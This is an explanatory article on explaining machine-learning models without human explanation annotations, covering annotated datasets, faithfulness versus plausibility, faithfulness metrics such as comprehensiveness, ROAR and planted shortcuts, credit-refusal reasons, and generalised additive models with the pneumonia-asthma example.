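# Explaining models without annotated explanations: interpretable models, post-hoc methods and what they cost in faithfulness

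## What it means to explain a model without annotated explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence, or interpretability, is the study of how to explain the workings of a machine-learning model in terms people can understand. This is hardest for neural networks, which turn an input into an answer through millions or billions of arithmetic operations that nobody wrote by hand. A developer can look up every number in such a network and still not know why it rejected one loan application and approved the next. Some explanation methods learn what a good explanation looks like from human annotations, such as marked words, named concepts or written justifications. Methods that don't use annotations either build the explanation into the model or compute it from the model after training.

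*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) uses the example of a film review that begins "this film is extraordinarily horrendous", after which the reviewer refuses to waste any more words on it. A sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, labels the review negative. An explanation of that output could highlight "extraordinarily horrendous". It could also give scores for properties a person would recognise, say 0.96 for "contempt" and 0.03 for "praise of the acting" (both numbers are invented here), or be a sentence such as "The reviewer thinks the film is too bad to be worth writing about." All three explanations sound sensible, but a person could have produced them from the review alone, without running the classifier.

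A task label is the answer that a model learns to predict, such as "negative" for a review. An explanation annotation is human-made data about the reasons for an answer, such as highlighted words, a named concept or a written justification. Almost every method that does without explanation annotations still uses task labels. For example, a classifier trained on a hundred thousand reviews that people marked positive or negative, without highlighting any words, has had plenty of human supervision but no explanation annotations.

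### Where annotated explanations come from

Wiegreffe and Marasović found 65 datasets of explanations for language tasks, and people annotated more than 90% of them. Some contain highlights, others contain free text, and a smaller group contains structured explanations, such as chains of facts that lead to an answer.

The standard collection for highlights is *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which combines seven existing datasets and adds annotations where they had gaps. Its training sets range from 1,600 film reviews to tens of thousands of fact-checking claims, and some are larger. In the table, length is in tokens (words or pieces of words), and κ measures agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

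| Dataset | Task | Average length | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a clinical trial report that a treatment changed an outcome? | 4,761 | not measured |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative? | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Do the sources support or refute a claim? | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Questions that need several sentences to answer | 303 | 0.73 |
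| CoS-E | Multiple-choice questions on common sense | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 16 | 0.74 |

DeYoung and colleagues call this agreement substantial or better. The figures probably overstate it a little, because several compare each annotator with a majority that included that annotator. The FEVER figure is also based on only 24 documents. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that agreement on highlights across the wider literature is often low, though usually better than random.

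Part of the trouble is that few projects instruct annotators to highlight all the evidence. If the instructions require only enough words to justify "negative", an annotator can stop at "extraordinarily horrendous". If they require all the evidence, the annotator must also highlight the refusal to waste more words, since that alone shows the verdict is negative.

Written reasons raise a different difficulty. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) adds such reasons to a corpus of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. The researchers hired 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the two sentences *and the correct label*, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and wrote a reason using at least half of them. The dataset has one reason per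 training pair and three per validation or test pair. Software caught template answers of the form "X implies Y", which made up 11% of the total, and workers redid them. The researchers still found an error rate of 9.62% in a sample of 1,000. The rate was 19.55% for entailment, where workers tended to give one argument when the pair needed several.

Automatic scoring of explanations is unreliable because two correct reasons for the same label can share hardly any words. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap, one human explanation scored 22.51 against the other two, and a trained model scored 22.40. Yet when researchers read the model's explanations for cases it had labelled correctly, they judged only about 35% of them correct. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), later researchers instead draw 50 to 100 explanations at random and compare them by hand.

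The usual resource for concepts is Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker with no expertise in birds labelled each image, and different workers might call similar bellies "red" or "rufous". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) made CUB the standard test for models that predict concepts first and then use them to predict the answer. It replaced the individual labels with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label, even if its wings aren't visible in the photograph.

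### Degrees of doing without

"Without annotation" can mean that no explanation labels exist at any stage. Tao Lei and colleagues built such a system in 2016. One network picks words from a text, a second predicts the answer from those words alone, and both learn only from whether the answer was right.

It can also mean that a model wrote the labels. Herrewijnen and colleagues distinguish human-annotated from model-annotated rationales, where a rationale is the part of the input offered as the reason for a prediction. In 2020, for instance, Sarthak Jain and colleagues used importance scores from one model as labels to train another to select words. This saves money on human annotation, but the first model's mistakes carry over into the labels.

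The loosest sense covers methods that learn without explanation labels but are then tested against human ones. For example, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes its list of bird concepts, such as "striped breast" and "dagger beak", from the human CUB labels so that it has human values to compare with.

DeYoung and colleagues show that this test can give odd results. They trained Lei's selector once with human highlights and once without. On e-SNLI, training with highlights raised word-level overlap with the annotators (an F1 score, at most 1) from 0.379 to 0.692. On film reviews, the selector trained without highlights matched the annotators slightly better than the one trained with them (0.322 against 0.285). On FEVER, the selector trained without highlights had zero overlap, but its predictions were almost as accurate as those of the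 version trained with them (0.718 against 0.719). The predicting network in this design receives only the selected words, so those are the words it used. Zero overlap means only that people would have picked other words.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two, and they invent a system to show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though none of the highlights reflect what the model relied on.

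In their more realistic case, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made it. They suggest this may be the worst possible outcome. It is presumably worse than having no explanation, because the judge would then at least know that the reasons were missing. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, cite experiments on recidivism, college admission and credit in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

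In ordinary measurements, too, the explanation that better matches human judgment can be less faithful to the model. DeYoung and colleagues scored the words of film reviews in several ways for the same classifier. Attention weights, which the network assigns to words as it reads, matched human highlights better than LIME, a method that deletes words and measures how the output changes. Attention scored 0.417 and LIME 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are removed, scoring 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. Random scores got 0.259 for matching human highlights and 0.058 for comprehensiveness, so LIME matched the highlights barely better than chance, but removing its top-ranked words lowered the model's confidence about three times as much as removing randomly ranked ones.

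Human annotation cannot settle which explanation is faithful, because annotators know the task but not the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to mark its real reasons, nobody would need the explanation. Using more annotators or better ones doesn't help. A film critic can say with authority why a review is negative, but has no special knowledge of why a particular network classified it as negative. The problem is worse when the model is wrong, because the e-SNLI workers were justifying the correct label, so their reasons support an answer the model didn't give.

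Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) come close to a direct test in *UNIREX*. They trained sentiment classifiers to depend on a chosen set of words. In one version these were the words people had highlighted, which match human judgement by definition. The highlights still did worse than integrated gradients, which computes word scores from the network's derivatives. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 for the highlights and 0.292 for integrated gradients. Sufficiency, the drop in confidence when only the chosen words remain, was 0.249 for the highlights and 0.171 for integrated gradients, where lower is better. The comprehensiveness gap could be noise, given the spread over three runs, but the sufficiency gap looks firmer. In another version the chosen words were exactly those people had *not* highlighted, and comprehensiveness was 0.242, no worse than for the human highlights.

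Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the majority-vote bird labels agree with the labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of pairs. If a model's concept predictions match the majority-vote labels much more closely than that, it must be inferring some of them from the look of the species, because the attribute itself often isn't visible. They also trained classifiers on the human per-image labels alone, which reached 37.5% accuracy at naming the species, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. The human concepts alone do not account for this difference, though some of it may be legitimate, since the labels are noisy and a yes-or-no label can't record degrees of evidence in a photograph.

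### What annotation does buy

Human explanations are still useful. In the studies that Herrewijnen and colleagues review, highlighting at most doubles annotation time, and some projects needed only a tenth of the usual training data once they had highlights. More relevant here, models trained on human reasons produce reasons that people like better.

*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compared two small convolutional networks, a design now well behind the state of the art. Both networks weighted the sentences of a film review by importance. One learned its weights from human highlights in 1,800 reviews, while the other learned them from positive and negative labels only. For 166 test reviews that both had classified correctly, crowdworkers saw the top three sentences from each network and chose which set better supported the verdict. They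 preferred the network trained on highlights in 43.47% of cases and the other in 20.48%, and rated the rest equal. They also preferred the sentences from the network without highlights to randomly chosen ones, by 57.23% to 15.66%. Accuracy was 90.0% with highlights and 88.5% without, a difference of three reviews in a test set of 200. The experiment measured only what readers prefer, because the workers had no way to tell whether either network relied on its three sentences.

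The e-SNLI experiments support the same conclusion. A network that predicted a label and then wrote an explanation was about as accurate as one that wrote no explanation (83.96% against 84.01%). When Camburu and colleagues made a network write the explanation first and predict the label from that explanation alone, the share of correct explanations rose to 64.27%, but accuracy fell to 81.71%.

UNIREX went further by training for task accuracy, faithfulness and similarity to human highlights at once. One version scored 85.8 out of 100 for similarity to human highlights, compared with 48.1 for integrated gradients, and lost nothing on accuracy or on the two faithfulness measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. However, training had rewarded those same two measures. Similarity stayed high even when only 0.5% of the training sentences had human highlights. Highlights that resembled human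 ones could still mislead readers. With a rival method that produced such highlights, readers correctly guessed the model's prediction 41.2% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the model often predicted the opposite of what its highlights suggested.

### Two beliefs about which models can be explained

An intrinsically interpretable model is designed so that part of its own computation serves as the explanation. In a small decision tree, for example, the path from the first question to the answer is both the calculation and the reason. A post-hoc method explains a model after training and plays no part in how the model is built. Some post-hoc methods are also model-agnostic, which means they need only the model's inputs and outputs and so work on any model, including one available only through a company's interface. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) note in *Post-hoc Interpretability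 for Neural NLP* that the two terms are not equivalent. A method that uses gradients, for instance, is post-hoc but needs access to the network's internals.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the disagreement of principle behind these terms. One camp, whose best-known advocate is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as any black box. The other holds that black boxes can also be explained, though it may be hard, and that they will always suit a wider range of uses. Companies mostly act as if the second camp were right, taking a general-purpose model off the shelf and thinking about explanations later.

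Madsen and colleagues favour neither post-hoc methods nor intrinsically interpretable designs. Post-hoc methods can't control the model they explain, so there may be no readable account of it. Intrinsic designs often constrain only one component of the model. Attention, for example, was popular for years because it is a weighted sum whose weights anyone can read. But the weights apply to internal representations, in which a recurrent network has already mixed information from different words, so a high weight at the position of "horrendous" doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

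Jacovi and Goldberg would treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify with the same tests used for post-hoc methods. They doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since one short enough to read has to leave something out. They want faithfulness judged by degree, for a given model and task or even for a single input.

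## How faithfulness is tested when there is no reference explanation

Nobody has a list of the true reasons behind a neural network's output, and the words people highlight as evidence can't replace one. Researchers therefore test an explanation by altering the input, running the model again and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. For example, if a classifier labelled a review negative because of the word "horrendous", deleting that word should lower the probability it assigns to that label.

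### Measures based on removing input

Let s(x) be the score, usually a probability, that a model gives its predicted class on the input x, and let R be the rationale. The two faithfulness measures of DeYoung and colleagues are then:

- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)
- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Higher comprehensiveness is better. Lower sufficiency is better, which is confusing, since a rationale that suffices has *low* sufficiency.

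Take an invented classifier and the two-word review "not good". The table gives the classifier's scores for every combination of the two words.

| Words the model receives | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Given the review "not good", the model predicts "negative" with a score of 0.9. If the rationale is "not", keeping only that word lowers the score to 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.3. Removing it lowers the score to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.8. If the rationale is "good", the values are 0.8 and 0.3, so "not" is better on both measures. The measures must rank the two words the same way here, because removing one word from a two-word review is the same as keeping the other, but they can rank rationales differently for longer inputs.

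Many methods score every word instead of selecting a few, so the tester must decide how many top-scoring words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues suggest using the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, which makes the test depend on human annotation again. They also test the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. Their baseline scores words at random, and some methods fail to beat it. On the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, the words with the highest attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.583, compared with 0.487 for random words (lower is better). DeYoung and colleagues don't claim that these are the best possible measures.

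Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define a measure that uses the attribution scores themselves, not just their order:

- infidelity = the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over many changes I

φ is the list of attribution scores, and I is the change that the tester subtracts from the input. The product φ·I is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. An infidelity of 0 means that every predicted drop matched the actual drop.

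In the "not good" example, 1 marks a word that is present and 0 marks one that is missing. Deleting "not" lowers the negative score by 0.8, and deleting "good" lowers it by 0.3. If the tester deletes only one word at a time, an attribution of 0.8 for "not" and 0.3 for "good" has an infidelity of 0. But deleting both words lowers the score by only 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5, while the attribution predicts a drop of 1.1. If the tester always deletes both words, the same attribution has an infidelity of 0.49. Any two numbers that add up to 0.4 would then have an infidelity of 0, including 0 for "not" and 0.4 for "good", even though deleting "not" alone lowers the score by 0.8. If the tester uses all three deletions, no attribution has an infidelity of 0.

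Tests of this kind assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it. It fails for "not" and "good", because the effect of "not" depends on whether "good" is there.

Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each optimal for some choice of the perturbation I. If the tester changes one feature by a tiny amount, the best explanation is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. If the tester sets one feature at a time to zero, the best is occlusion, which records the drop in output when each feature is removed. If the tester deletes random sets of features drawn from a particular distribution, the best is Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. The choice of perturbation therefore partly determines which method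 scores best.

Explanations can also be tested for sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Low sensitivity seems desirable because people will distrust an explanation that changes when the input and output barely do. However, it is worth having only if the explanation also predicts the model's behaviour, since an explanation that is identical for every input has zero sensitivity and is useless.

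### The problem of damaged inputs

All these measures run the model on inputs with parts missing, such as a film review without half its words or a photograph covered in grey squares. These inputs may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may behave arbitrarily on them. A drop in score can therefore come from the damage to the input rather than the loss of evidence.

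Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The network classified 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of each image with its average colour values. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence was therefore still there, and the original network had failed because it had not been trained on such images.

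The damage can also make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the answer, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones at the top. Removing the top-ranked features should not have affected accuracy, but it fell quickly when they did not retrain the model.

### Removing features and retraining

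Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The researchers replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. If the method found the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall steeply. On the artificial data the test worked as intended, and accuracy under the worst ranking stayed level until the useful features began to disappear.

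Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to ImageNet and two smaller image datasets, one of food and one of birds. To compare 18 methods and variants, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. As controls, they removed pixels at random and along edges, which requires no information about the model.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) all did worse than random removal, on every dataset and at every level. These methods had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. SmoothGrad, which averages the importance maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, was no better than random either. Two variants, one that squares the maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random, for reasons Hooker and colleagues could not explain.

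The shape of the maps may be part of the answer. The two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. A missing pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours, which is why Yeh and colleagues prefer to remove square patches. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives some evidence that shape matters. Its method did slightly worse on ROAR than two rivals with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps closed the gap. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so ROAR scores must partly depend on how compact the maps are. Compactness can't explain why gradients did worse than random removal, which is even more scattered. Perhaps the pattern of grey pixels itself carries information. If a method removes the outline of a bird, the new network can still detect the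 bird's shape from the missing pixels.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one the method explained. If reviews always contain both "horrendous" and "awful", and a classifier uses only "horrendous", then an explanation that names "horrendous" is right. But when that word is removed, a new classifier learns from "awful" and loses no accuracy, so ROAR would count the explanation as wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem. They reply that as more features are removed, accuracy will eventually drop sharply, once the last copy of the information is gone. They consider it very likely that pixels whose removal causes a drop mattered to the original network, but strictly the drop shows only that those pixels helped to predict the label.

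ROAR scores a method over a whole dataset, so a good result doesn't mean that the explanation of one loan refusal is faithful. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, which is why *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* used ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images.

### Planting a known reason

Another approach is to build a model whose reason for its predictions is known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) start with a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a shortcut. Earlier research had found film-review classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A good explanation should reveal such a shortcut, but explanation methods often disagree. For one sentence and one model, a version of the gradient ranked the word "eastwood" highest, LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated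 gradients put it in the middle. The developer couldn't tell from these rankings whether the model relied on names.

Bastings and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts in three datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments on Wikipedia. They added tokens that occurred nowhere in the original text and used them to set the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In a harder one, the token counted only if another special token was also present. In the hardest, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label. The altered examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two harder versions, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that a token on its own was neither unusual nor predictive of the label.

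To check that the models had learned the shortcuts, they trained BERT, a widely used language model, and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and tested them on examples that all contained a shortcut. Accuracy was at least 99.7%. The same kinds of model trained without the planted data scored 50%, the same as guessing, so nothing else in those examples could have revealed the answer. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.6 points on average. Testing with planted shortcuts gives stronger evidence than the common check of scrambling a model's weights to see whether its explanations change, because a change doesn't show that the original explanation was right.

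Because the model is known to rely on the shortcut, a method's ranking of the words can be scored by precision and rank. For a shortcut of k words, precision is the share of the k top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. Rank is the position of the lowest-ranked shortcut word. If a method ranks the two words of a shortcut first and seventh, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 7.

Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Results also depended heavily on details that papers often treat as minor, such as whether the gradient is computed from the final probability or the raw score before it, and which baseline input integrated gradients uses. A result for integrated gradients is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

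This test covers only the kinds of reason that researchers thought to plant. Bastings and colleagues chose words and short combinations because highlights can show them. A highlight could hardly convey a grammatical rule, so the test can't show how well an explanation method handles one. The planted reasons are also unusually simple, because one or two tokens fully determine the label. In an ordinary review, a dozen words may each contribute a little, and a method that easily finds a planted token could still rank those words badly.

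### Making missing words familiar

The damage problem would shrink if the model had been trained on incomplete inputs. Madsen and colleagues describe models designed so that faithfulness is easy to measure as one way past the debate over post-hoc methods and interpretable designs. In one such design, training with random masking, the developer replaces a random share of the words in the training examples with a mask token, and the model still has to predict the label. A review with most of its words hidden then resembles the training inputs. The score of 0.6 for "not" alone becomes the model's trained estimate for a review in which only that word is visible.

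A tester can then remove words without retraining anything, and the tested model is the one people use. The ROAR results make it plausible that such training works, because networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing could still use the remaining pixels. However, each of those networks was trained with only one level of removal, while a model for this purpose must handle any level.

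Masking random words during training doesn't fully match the test, which removes the words an explanation method ranks as most important. A review that has lost its words of praise or blame may be rare even among randomly masked reviews, so the tester still has to check that such inputs are familiar to the model. Random masking also doesn't help with a model that somebody else has already trained, or that a company offers only through an interface. Even with random masking, the score for "not" alone shows how the model treats "not" without "good", which may differ from how it used "not" when "good" was present.

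Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, test explanations on real inputs instead of altered ones. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". They take other photographs that contain a zebra and measure the proportion that the classifier also labels "savannah". They call this proportion sufficiency as well, but here higher is better. A related measure, consistency, compares only inputs that received the same explanation. Both measures depend on where people use the system, so an explanation of an animal recogniser that leaves out marsupials may score well in North America but badly in Australia.

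This test works best for explanations that apply to many inputs. If every review gets a different set of highlighted words, no two reviews share an explanation and there is nothing to compare. The test can also mislead on real inputs, where features often occur together. Photographs of zebras, for example, usually contain dry grass. A classifier that uses only the grass would label nearly all of them savannah, so the explanation "contains a zebra" would score well even though the zebra did not affect the prediction.

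### When the measures disagree

The same explanation can pass one test and fail another. In results that DeYoung and colleagues report but don't discuss, gradients beat attention weights on comprehensiveness but lost to them on sufficiency on five of seven datasets. For the fact-checking claims of FEVER, gradients scored 0.059 on comprehensiveness and attention weights 0.037. Their sufficiency scores, where lower is better, were 0.136 and 0.122. The gaps are small and some may be noise, but a researcher who reported only one measure would have ranked the two methods differently depending on which measure they chose.

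Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are to be expected. They break a faithfulness test into three choices:

- **Comparison:** which altered inputs the tester compares with the original.
- **Assessment:** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how the tester combines the results into one number.

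Comprehensiveness compares the full input with the input without the rationale, and a larger drop in score counts in the explanation's favour. There is only one comparison, so no aggregation is needed. For infidelity, the comparisons are random changes to the input, the assessment is the squared error of the predicted drop, and the aggregation is an average. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in this form. ROAR doesn't fit because it changes the model as well as the input.

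Their appendix describes an invented model with four features, whose score is 20 when all four are present. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the example doesn't depend on strange behaviour. Three explanations each assign a number to every feature, and the two features with the highest numbers form each explanation's rationale.

| Attribution scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
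|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The rationale of features 2 and 3 is best on sufficiency, because those features alone keep the score at 7, compared with 6 for features 3 and 4. The rationale of features 3 and 4 is best on comprehensiveness, because removing them leaves a score of 1, compared with 5 when features 2 and 3 are removed. The attribution in the top row has an infidelity of 0, because it predicts the effect of deleting any single feature exactly, but its rationale is the worst of the three on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

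According to Shanklin and colleagues, the measures disagree because a rationale could mean either that the prediction depends on these features or that these features are enough for the prediction. If a review contains both "awful" and "horrendous", and either word is enough for a negative prediction, then "awful" is enough by itself, but the prediction doesn't depend on it. They conclude that no measure is correct in general, and that whoever picks one should justify it by what the explanation is for. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also doubts that one metric can serve every task.

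### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their idea on the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and official guidance requires these to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This amounts to a legal demand for faithfulness, but the guidance doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons.

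Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method in 2022 for choosing which factors to list in a notice to a rejected credit applicant. It uses a version of Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant among factors such as credit history. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the notice that scores best on a particular faithfulness test, and then examine two choices within that test.

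One choice is which reference applicant to use for comparison. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the particular application, and applicants need to know where they fell short of the standard. One example in the official guidance supports this preference by comparing applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score.

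Factors that act together are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments raise it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The bank's method splits the 4 equally between the two combined factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the combined factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the bank's figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

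Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open.

Shanklin and colleagues are right that a rationale can't be accurate or inaccurate until someone specifies what it means. But justifying the choices in a test by intended use can leave much undecided, as their own example shows. Intended use, with help from unusually detailed official guidance, determined the choice of reference applicant but not how to treat combined factors. They didn't try to settle the choices of assessment and aggregation. A developer who wants to know why a classifier misread a film review has no such guidance, and could try several tests and then find a purpose that justifies the one with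 the most flattering result. They want testers to report their choices and reasons, which would make this easier to spot, but fixing the choices before seeing any results would be a better safeguard.

A well-justified test can still give a bad measurement. Replacing some of an applicant's details with those of the reference applicant may produce a combination that the lender's model was never trained on. This is the problem of damaged inputs again, which Shanklin and colleagues treat as a separate question.

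Their framework is also limited because every test in it uses only the model's scores. An explanation would get the same grade for two models that always give the same scores, even if they computed those scores in entirely different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg write that one assumption behind existing tests is that such models reason alike. That assumption may be harmless for a refused applicant, who needs to know which changes would have altered the decision, but it is of little use to a researcher who wants to know what happens inside the network.

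## Additive models whose explanation is the model itself

A generalised additive model, or GAM, has one curve for each feature and adds up the values of those curves. Anyone can read the whole calculation, so nobody has to infer what the model does by altering its inputs. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will die, the calculation is:

- log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

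β₀ is a constant, the intercept. x₁ to xₙ are the features, and f₁ to fₙ are the curves, which the model learns from data. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0 stands for 50% and −2.2 for about 10%. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

### A prediction as a sum

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model of this kind to predict whether patients with pneumonia would die. The table shows a much shortened version for an 82-year-old with asthma and a very high fever. The age and fever values roughly match the real model's, but the asthma value is invented.

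| Term | Patient | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | −2.2 |
| Age | 82 | +0.2 |
| Temperature | 41.6°C | +1.0 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.3 |
| **Total** | | **−1.3** |

A total of −1.3 corresponds to a 21% risk of death. Without the asthma term, the total would be −1.0 and the risk 27%. Tests that remove input features often assume that features contribute independently. That assumption holds here because asthma contributes −0.3 whatever the patient's age or temperature.

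The contributions add up exactly in log-odds but not in probabilities. For a patient whose other terms add up to −4, the same −0.3 lowers the risk only from 1.8% to 1.3%.

A contribution also needs a zero point. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that a developer could add any amount to one curve and subtract it from the intercept without changing any prediction. Developers therefore usually shift each curve so that its average over the data is zero. The +0.2 for age then means that being 82 adds risk compared with the average patient.

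### How the curves are fitted

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves from small decision trees. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes how the algorithm first grows a shallow tree that predicts the outcome from the first feature alone. The algorithm then grows a second tree that uses only the second feature to predict the remaining error. It continues through all the features, then repeats the cycle. Because each tree uses a single feature, all the trees for a feature such as age add up to one step-shaped curve. According to *InterpretML* (2019), each tree makes such a small correction that the order of the features hardly matters.

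Caruana and colleagues refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. They used the spread across these fits to put error bars on each curve.

Some effects depend on two features together. In the pneumonia data, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. No sum of an age curve and a cancer curve can reproduce this. The algorithm therefore fits the single-feature curves first, ranks all pairs of features by how well they predict the remaining error, and adds a term for each of the best pairs. The 46 pneumonia features form 1,035 pairs, of which the final model used ten. A reader can view each pair's term as a heat map. The prediction is still an exact sum of the terms, but the effect of age on one patient is split between the age curve and the terms for every pair that includes age.

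Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replace each curve with a small neural network that receives only one feature. The network's weights are as unreadable as any others, but a plot of its output against that feature shows everything it can do. Agarwal and colleagues claim accuracy similar to that of the best existing GAMs, and more flexibility because developers can combine the networks with other neural components. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) makes the stronger claim that these models perform better than other GAMs.

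Short decision trees and rule lists are also their own explanations. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides the answer. Unlike the separate curves of an additive model, trees and rules show how features act in combination, but they become unreadable as they grow. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) limited its trees to six levels of questions.

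### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia data came from a 1990s project to predict which patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely stay at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is chance level.

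The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients because a separate rule-learning system had produced a readable rule saying that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending asthmatics home because a model rated them low-risk would have put them in danger. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

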